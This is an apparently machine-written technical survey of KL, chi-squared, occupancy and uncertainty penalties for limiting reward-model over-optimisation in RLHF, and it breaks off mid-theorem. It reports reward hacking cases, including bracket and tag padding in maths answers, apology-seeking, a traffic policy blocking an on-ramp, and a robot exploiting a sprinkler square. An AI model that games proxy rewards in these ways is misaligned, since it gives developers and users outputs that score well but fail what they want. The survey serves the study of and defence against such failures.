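# Occupancy and uncertainty penalties as alternatives to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

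## How a KL penalty limits optimisation against an imperfect reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, and sometimes other systems, on people's judgements of their outputs, which suits tasks where a good result is easier to recognise than to specify. Developers collect comparisons between outputs, fit a reward model that predicts which output a person would prefer, and use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. The reward model only approximates what people want, so training hard against it can produce outputs that score well but that nobody likes. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's choices have moved from the starting model's.

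Two families of proposals would replace or supplement the KL penalty. One penalises change in the situations the model reaches, because a small change in behaviour can lead to very different ones. The other lowers the reward wherever the reward model's score is uncertain. Both assume that the reward model is reliable only in some situations, but they differ in how to identify those situations during training.

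### From comparisons to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained such policies at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts, using a pipeline that much later work has copied. They first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on summaries written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This produced the reference policy, which is the starting point for reinforcement learning and the policy to which the trained one is compared. They then showed hired labellers pairs of summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. They also started the reward model from the fine-tuned model, adding an output layer that produces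 a single number.

The labellers never supplied numbers, so the numbers have to come from an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it sets the probability that a person prefers the first at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point gap gives it a 95% chance. Training makes the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from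 Human Feedback*, comparisons identify only differences in score, because adding a constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged.

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, meaning a learned or hand-written reward that training maximises in place of the true reward. The true reward is what the designer wants to maximise, but it cannot be observed during training.

### Where the scores fail, and why training finds the failures

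In the standard recipe, both responses in a comparison come from the SFT model, so the reward model is fitted to human preferences over the kind of text that the SFT model writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) examines what happens once reinforcement learning has changed the policy. Almost certainly, no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, so fitting yields the best approximation on SFT responses. A different set of parameters would generally be more accurate on the new policy's responses. Collecting more comparisons of SFT responses, even an unlimited number, would not fix this.

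They illustrate this with a toy problem in which an action is a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units. The network ranked pairs of actions well near the starting policy. As the policy moved away, the network's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. A network this small will almost inevitably fit poorly elsewhere, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a large model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that a reward model built from a finite set of preferences is inaccurate even before the policy shifts.

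Reinforcement learning samples responses, scores them with the reward model, and raises the probability of those that scored above the rest. Responses that the reward model overrates become more common, while those it underrates drop out of the samples. The next round samples from the updated policy, so the errors that remain are mostly overestimates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had come to score apologies highly; a policy trained against such a model can raise its reward by apologising, whatever the question. In an experiment by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), a small model learned to fill its answers to maths problems with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The language model that graded the answers gave them sharply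 higher scores, while accuracy on the test set peaked early.

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. To plot it, experimenters usually use a larger or better reward model, called a gold reward model, in place of the true reward.

One remedy for an imperfect reward model is to keep updating it with new human judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected comparisons of the current policy's outputs throughout training and used them to refit the reward model. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained only on the original comparisons. On simpler tasks of continuing a text in a given style, the new comparisons made no difference. Collecting them is also slow and expensive, while a penalty adds almost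 no expense.

### The KL-regularised objective

The standard objective rewards a high score and charges for distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The penalty for a single sampled response is $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which applies the penalty at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. If a token is less likely under the trained policy than under the reference, its penalty is negative and acts as a small bonus, but the average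 penalty over responses sampled from the trained policy is never negative.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the KL penalty discourages movement away from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of one in a million and the trained policy gives it one in ten. The log-ratio is 11.5, so at $\beta = 0.05$, the default in the 2025 experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty is 0.58 points. Under Bradley–Terry, a score gap of that size corresponds to a 64% preference, so a modest overestimate by the reward model can offset the penalty for a very large change in probability.

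The objective has an exact solution when the policy is free to take any form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training tilts the reference policy towards high scores, and $\beta$ sets the steepness of the tilt. If the reward model overrates one response relative to another by $\Delta r$, the odds between them shift by a factor of $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives in tracing labelling errors through the pipeline. An error of one point multiplies the odds by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and how far short depends on the model and the optimiser.

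As $\beta$ grows, the solution approaches the reference policy. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the solution concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference supports (*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory). A language model gives every possible string some probability above zero, so this restriction excludes nothing. Values in between are hard to choose. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, so in some experiments they fixed a target distance and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% per update to hold it.

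According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and stops them from becoming too different from those in the reward model's training data. Ackermann and colleagues (2025) treat the second purpose as the main one. After refitting the reward model to suit the current policy, they also moved the penalty's reference point to that policy, because the scores were now accurate there. On this view, distance from the reference policy matters only as a stand-in for the unreliability of the score.

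### States, actions and the occupancy measure

So far a whole response has counted as a single choice. Many tasks involve a sequence of choices, each affecting what comes next, and reinforcement learning describes them with a Markov decision process. At each step the policy picks an action $a$ in the current state $s$, and the system moves to state $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. For example, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a simulator in which the policy monitors the glucose level of a patient with diabetes and decides how much insulin to give. Each dose changes the glucose levels the policy will face later.

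Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $t$ steps ahead carries weight $\gamma^t$, and the (normalised) return of a policy is

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights sum to one. The occupancy measure uses the same weights to record where the policy spends its time:

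$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\;a_t=a\}\Big].$$

It is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. (A simpler version ignores the action and counts states alone.) The reward at step $t$ equals the sum of $\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,a_t=a\}\,R(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs, because exactly one indicator is switched on. Putting that sum into the return and exchanging the order of summation gives

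$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The return is therefore the expected reward under the occupancy measure. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy keeps the patient's glucose in the healthy range for the first ten steps and outside it after that. The first ten weights sum to $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65, so the healthy range has occupancy 0.65. If the reward is 1 inside the range and 0 outside, the return is also 0.65.

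The identity holds for every reward function, including the true reward $R$, which nobody can write down. The proxy $\tilde R$ therefore overstates a policy's return by $\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,[\tilde R(s,a)-R(s,a)]$, and errors in states that the policy never enters contribute nothing to this sum.

The action-level KL penalty in this setting is the discounted sum of the KL divergences between the trained and reference policies' action distributions at each state the trained policy visits. An occupancy penalty measures the divergence between $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, so unlike the action-level penalty, it compares how often the two policies reach each state. For a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops, the state is the prompt, which the policy cannot influence, so the two comparisons coincide.

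### KL and chi-squared divergence

A penalty also needs a way of measuring the difference between two distributions, and that choice is separate from the choice of which distributions to compare. For a trained distribution $p$ and a reference $q$, the main candidates are

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad \chi^2(p\|q)=\sum_i q_i\Big(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\Big)^2.$$

KL is the average log-ratio under the trained distribution. Chi-squared is the expected squared relative difference under the reference. Both are zero when the distributions match. With only two outcomes, an odd response and an ordinary one, a few values show how they part ways:

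| Odd response under the reference | Odd response after training | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 3.91 | 2,499 |

For a small shift between common outcomes, chi-squared is about twice KL, which a change of coefficient would offset. Between the second row and the third, the odd response becomes a hundred times rarer under the reference, and KL rises by a factor of 2.4 while chi-squared rises by a factor of about a hundred. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same contrast using the log-ratio between the two distributions: the KL penalty grows linearly with it and the chi-squared penalty exponentially. Whether the steeper penalty is an advantage depends on whether responses that are very rare under the reference are the ones the reward model gets wrong.

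### Missing data and noisy labels

Distance from the reference policy is an indirect sign that a score may be wrong. An estimate of the score's uncertainty would be a more direct sign, but uncertainty has more than one source. The most visible is disagreement between people. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, the researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of four-way comparisons, where guessing gives 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of sentiment comparisons and 46% of summary comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used two-way comparisons, where guessing gives 50%, and coached their labellers closely. They reported 77% agreement between labellers and researchers and 73% among the researchers.

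This is label noise, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, and it need not make the reward model wrong. If people split evenly over two summaries, the correct difference in score is zero, and more votes will not change that. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, treats the Bradley–Terry model as already accounting for the randomness of the choice, so the uncertainty that remains in the score is epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little data. Epistemic uncertainty is large for a response unlike any in the comparisons, because many scoring functions fit the data about equally well but give that response different scores.

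An uncertainty penalty aimed at reward-model error seems to need only epistemic uncertainty, since penalising label noise also penalises accurately scored responses about which tastes differ. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also counts disagreement among annotators as a warning sign, because such disagreement suggests that the objective itself is ambiguous. Labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that if the raters' condition shifts their choices systematically, the shift can pass into the fitted reward. Collecting more labels from the same raters would then reduce epistemic uncertainty without correcting the error.

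### What a good penalty has to track

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, shows that the reward term makes the KL-regularised optimum favour a worse sample over a better one only when the proxy and the true reward rank the two in opposite order. Where the rankings agree, the proxy is reliable and a penalty only slows learning. A good penalty should therefore be large where the reward model is wrong, especially where it scores too high, and small where it is right. A penalty of exactly $\tilde R - R$ at every point would turn the proxy into the true reward. Nobody can compute that, so each proposal uses a computable substitute, such as a log-ratio of probabilities, a change in occupancy, or the spread of scores across several reward models.

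Distance from the reference policy is an imperfect substitute for a measure of reward error, as 2026 experiments by Ackermann and colleagues show. They trained small models on school maths problems with two kinds of reward. When a rule checked the final answer, which left little room for error in the reward, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without a KL penalty and 44.2% with one. When a language model graded the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. Under the rule-based reward, the larger model did almost as well with the penalty (72.4%) as without it (72.9%), so it is uncertain how much accuracy the penalty takes away. Some developers have nonetheless dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards.

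Testing a penalty against this criterion requires knowing the reward's error on the policy's own samples, since a fixed benchmark can miss failures that appear only after the policy has changed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured this error on tasks with an answer key, checking all 25,600 samples from each training run. Its reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so it never overstated accuracy as the policy changed, though the run was short. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so a gold reward model has to label the samples instead. In both cases, the test is whether the penalty rises on responses that the reward model over-scores and stays low on those it scores correctly as the policy changes.

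## The case for the action-level KL penalty, and where it gives no protection

The action-level KL penalty does not depend on the reward model, so it penalizes a response that deserves its high score as much as one scored highly by mistake, if training has made both more likely by the same factor. Its defenders answer that the penalty takes little compute, that it keeps a language model's output varied, and that a policy close to the reference can exploit most reward errors only to a limited extent. The last claim depends on how rare very large errors are.

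### What the penalty costs to compute

At each step a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To calculate the penalty, developers run the reference model over text the policy has already written and compare its probabilities with the policy's. The reference is the saved starting point, so they don't have to train another model, but they must keep it in memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning for science and maths problems, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference together did not fit on two H100 processors.

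The KL divergence can be computed exactly only for one token at a time, by summing over the vocabulary. For whole responses, the sum would cover every possible text, which is intractable, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Training code therefore estimates the divergence by averaging over sampled responses. If $\rho$ is the reference policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the trained policy's, the simplest estimator, K1, is $-\log\rho$, and another, K3, is $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), both have the right expected value, but only K1 can be negative.

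A correct estimate of the penalty can still train the policy incorrectly. If a developer subtracts K1 from the reward, the update follows the true gradient of the penalty. If the developer puts K1 in the training loss and differentiates it, the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition maths. Runs with K1 in the reward were stable, while several with K1 in the loss were not. K3 led to collapse in the reward but was stable in the loss, where the popular algorithm GRPO places it, although its gradient there is biased. K1 in the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient, also produced the better models on maths and on college science questions outside the training task. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) likewise reports gains from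 an unbiased gradient. Some published comparisons of training with and without a KL penalty may therefore have tested a different penalty from the one in their formulas.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give a justification for the penalty that doesn't depend on errors in the reward. Even with a perfect reward, the best policy without a penalty would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They call this distribution collapse, and argue that nobody would want a language model that produces only one text, even if that text were the best. Earlier experiments on translation, summarisation and dialogue had shown milder forms of collapse, such as repetition and loss of fluency.

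With the penalty, the best policy is the tilted distribution $\pi^*$, with normalising constant $Z$. Solving its formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on the trained policy, maximising the objective means moving that policy as close as possible to $\pi^*$. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Training is then variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to the posterior among those the network can represent. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps.

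On this view, a developer can ask separately whether $\pi^*$ describes the desired behaviour and how well training approximates it. Korbak and colleagues mainly address the second question. They take the reward model as given, and list its vulnerability to exploitation as a limitation of RLHF that their argument does not resolve. If the scores are wrong, $\pi^*$ is wrong too, and a closer approximation can make the outputs worse. A single $\beta$ also gives every score the same weight as evidence, however few comparisons support it.

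### Gold reward against distance

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in RLHF experiments, the average proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how the gold reward changes as the KL divergence grows. Their gold reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

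They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, which samples $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-N leaves the policy's parameters alone, and its KL divergence follows from the formula $\log N-(N-1)/N$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

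Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, and larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, which put the peak higher and at a larger $d$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, or a KL of about 6 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The formula then predicted results up to $N=60{,}000$, or 10 nats, which is better evidence for it than its fit to the original data.

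Results on individual prompts were much less regular than the averages. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, a policy using the 12-million-parameter proxy answered "A sponge" at $N=10$ and gave a sentence about tornadoes at $N=100$. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N had done very different amounts of optimisation at equal KL. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning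 reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare optimisation across methods. Changes unrelated to the reward can increase KL without causing harm, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's coefficient. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping the run early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, but warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) drew the general lesson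 that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL.

The penalty therefore did not steer the policy towards better responses, which removes one argument for it. A more modest argument is that, for a fixed method, KL consistently showed when to stop, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same divergence. The curve has also fitted results outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

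Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. From $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$, no policy can gain more than

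$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference cannot raise this ceiling, so the sensible budget grows only with the logarithm of the data. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles it.

They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely. For the smallest proxy, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, not significantly better than the 0.990 for $\log M$, but for the larger proxies $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. These results come from best-of-N and from reweighting sampled responses, so nobody yet knows whether the rule holds when reinforcement learning changes the policy itself.

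### Catastrophic Goodhart

The square root in that bound comes from a general inequality, which also gives the KL penalty its best theoretical defence. Let $X$ be any quantity that averages zero under the reference policy. For every $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[X]\;\le\;\frac{1}{t}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{tX}\big]\Big).$$

If $X$ is normally distributed under the reference with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best choice of $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. When $X$ is the reward model's error, a policy with a KL divergence of half a nat from the reference can therefore raise the average error by at most one standard deviation, and a policy at two nats by at most two. The bound holds even if we don't know which responses the reward model gets wrong.

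The guarantee requires $\mathbb{E}[e^{tX}]$ to be finite for some positive $t$. This condition fails when $X$ is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a level $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $x$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the protection then disappears completely. A policy can make errors above a high threshold $L$ occur with probability $c/L$. This raises the average error by about $c$ or more, and the KL divergence is at most about $(c/L)\log(1/q)$, where $q$ is the reference probability of exceeding $L$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q)$ grows more slowly than $L$, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as $L$ rises, while the increase in average error remains. Since $c$ can be any number, a policy can obtain arbitrarily high proxy reward with negligible KL divergence.

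If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference has almost the same average true reward as the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They extend the proof to language models, where each action adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

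A single rare outcome illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose the reference policy produces it once in a billion responses and the trained policy produces it 1% of the time. The divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}}\approx 0.161-0.010=0.151\text{ nats}.$$

With $\beta=0.05$ the penalty is 0.0076 points, so the gain in reward exceeds the penalty if the outcome scores more than 0.76 points above the average. How much a policy can gain this way depends on the tail of the error distribution. Under a normal distribution, an error with a one-in-a-billion chance of being exceeded is about 6 standard deviations above the mean. If the policy produces an error of that size 1% of the time, the average error rises by 0.06 standard deviations. Under a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example, the corresponding error is about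 600 standard deviations above the mean. The same change raises the average by 6 standard deviations, with the same KL divergence of 0.151 nats.

The chi-squared divergence of this policy is about $0.01^2/10^{-9}$, or 100,000. A chi-squared penalty would be substantial even with a coefficient thousands of times smaller than the KL coefficient, but it would be just as large for a rare response that deserved its high score. Kwa and colleagues note that KL between state occupancies has the same weakness as action-level KL. For generated text, the two are equal.

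### How heavy are the tails?

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. This sequence was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

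On this evidence, catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical danger for those two models. However, 16,000 samples provide very little information about one-in-a-billion events, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. The tests also measured the distribution of scores, but the theorem is about errors. Kwa and colleagues regard light-tailed scores as a strong sign of light-tailed errors, and expect heavier tails where rewards come from real-world outcomes such as financial returns. A bounded reward rules out the problem, but it would give a trading agent no incentive to avoid further losses beyond the cap.

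Light tails are also not enough on their own. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward. This can fail without independence, as their counterexample shows. The true reward is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of it, but the error varies only where the true reward is mediocre. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually finds only mediocre responses with large errors, and the gain in true reward disappears. They suspect that such dependence explains the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. If so, the over-optimisation seen in experiments has a different cause from the one in their theorem.

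Another reply to the theorem is that it proves bad policies exist but not that training would find them. Reinforcement learning reinforces only what the policy samples, and a response with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly never appear in a run of a few million samples. This is reassuring about isolated, improbable responses, but less so where a series of slightly odd responses, each scoring above the last, leads the policy towards a very odd one, as happened with the maths model that learned to add brackets and made-up tags.

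### Where developers keep the term and where they drop it

The KL penalty is still standard when the reward is a learned model of preferences. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a typical part of RLHF, and Aouad and colleagues describe limiting divergence as the consensus recipe.

Practice changed mainly in training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. It removed the KL term on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The model scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 47 for an earlier DeepSeek model built on the same base. In the published breakdown, the improvement comes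 from five other changes, and removing the penalty is not listed. Training can therefore succeed without the KL term, but the result doesn't show that dropping it helped.

*UloRL* (2025) also removed the KL term, for very long outputs. *Olmo 3* (December 2025), the report on an open family of language models, called removing the term common practice and said that doing so caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. This fits the view that the penalty is a proxy for how unreliable the score is, since an answer checker gives the model less to exploit. But *Aryabhata 2* removed the term because of a memory limit, so the popularity of the change is weak evidence about its effect on rewards.

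Some work on verifiable tasks, such as *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), keeps the KL term in its loss. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end of a task. However, that term measured distance from the recent policy that had generated the training samples, so that several updates could safely reuse them. Shah and colleagues found a similar benefit from KL to the original model in asynchronous training, where the samples come from an out-of-date copy of the policy. Their reward was an answer checker, so the penalty was helping with stale data rather than a faulty reward model.

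## The case for penalising changes in the states a policy visits

The action-level KL penalty does not measure where a policy's actions lead. A policy that doses insulin or drives a car acts at every step, so small changes in its actions can take it to very different states. The workshop paper *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2023) argued for penalising changes in the occupancy measure instead. A later paper, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., ICLR 2025), derives the form of the penalty from an assumption about how the proxy reward relates to the true reward.

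### Small changes of action, large changes of state

In a longer version of the workshop paper, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) give the example of an autonomous car on a cliff road. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road, while the proxy reward favours arriving quickly. Sharp turns towards the edge are rare, and making them slightly more common barely changes the action distributions but greatly increases the time the car spends wrecked below the cliff. An action-level penalty strong enough to prevent this would also stop the car from improving its driving.

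In the glucose simulator, the proxy reward prioritises the cost of insulin, so a policy trained on it tends to give slightly less insulin. Its dose in any one state is much like the reference policy's, but the patient's typical glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range.

Comparing action distributions can also place a good policy farther from the reference than a bad one. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. One square contains a sprinkler, and a robot standing there perceives every tomato as watered, so the proxy reward is high and the true reward is not. A policy that heads for the sprinkler is closer to the reference in action-level KL than the policy that waters the most tomatoes. The order reverses when distance is measured by occupancy, because the reference and the better policy both spend most of their time watering.

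Because the return is the expected reward under the occupancy measure, any reward function with values between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$|J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)|\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}|\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)|.$$

This bound also applies to the true reward, whereas action-level KL has no comparable guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any KL limit, however small, there is an environment where a policy within the limit loses almost the whole possible range of true return, and the best policy exceeds the limit by an arbitrarily large amount.

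However, the occupancy bound only limits how much the true reward can change. It does not involve the proxy reward, so it gives no reason to expect that training on the proxy will help unless we also assume some connection between the two rewards.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward $\tilde R$ has a positive correlation with the true reward $R$ on the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits:

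$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0.$$

Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each state-action pair weighted by its occupancy.

In the traffic simulator, the proxy is the average speed of all cars, and the true reward depends on commute times. The two are correlated when people drive. A policy trained on average speed permanently stops a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows freely but the cars behind the stopped one never arrive. Human drivers almost never do this, so a correlation measured on human driving provides no information about such behaviour.

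Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is narrower than over-optimisation. A policy whose true reward rises ten points above the reference policy's and then falls by five has over-optimised, but it has not hacked the reward because it still earns more than the reference policy. The definition also excludes bad proxies that were uncorrelated with the true reward from the start.

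A learned reward can meet the condition if it fits well. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on reference behaviour is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r\ge 1-\varepsilon$. The result applies only indirectly to RLHF, because comparisons determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt. The reward model may therefore add a different constant to the scores for each prompt, which can lower the correlation across prompts.

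### A lower bound on the true reward

Theorem 5.1 in *Correlated Proxies* converts the correlation into a guarantee. If the trained policy never visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, then

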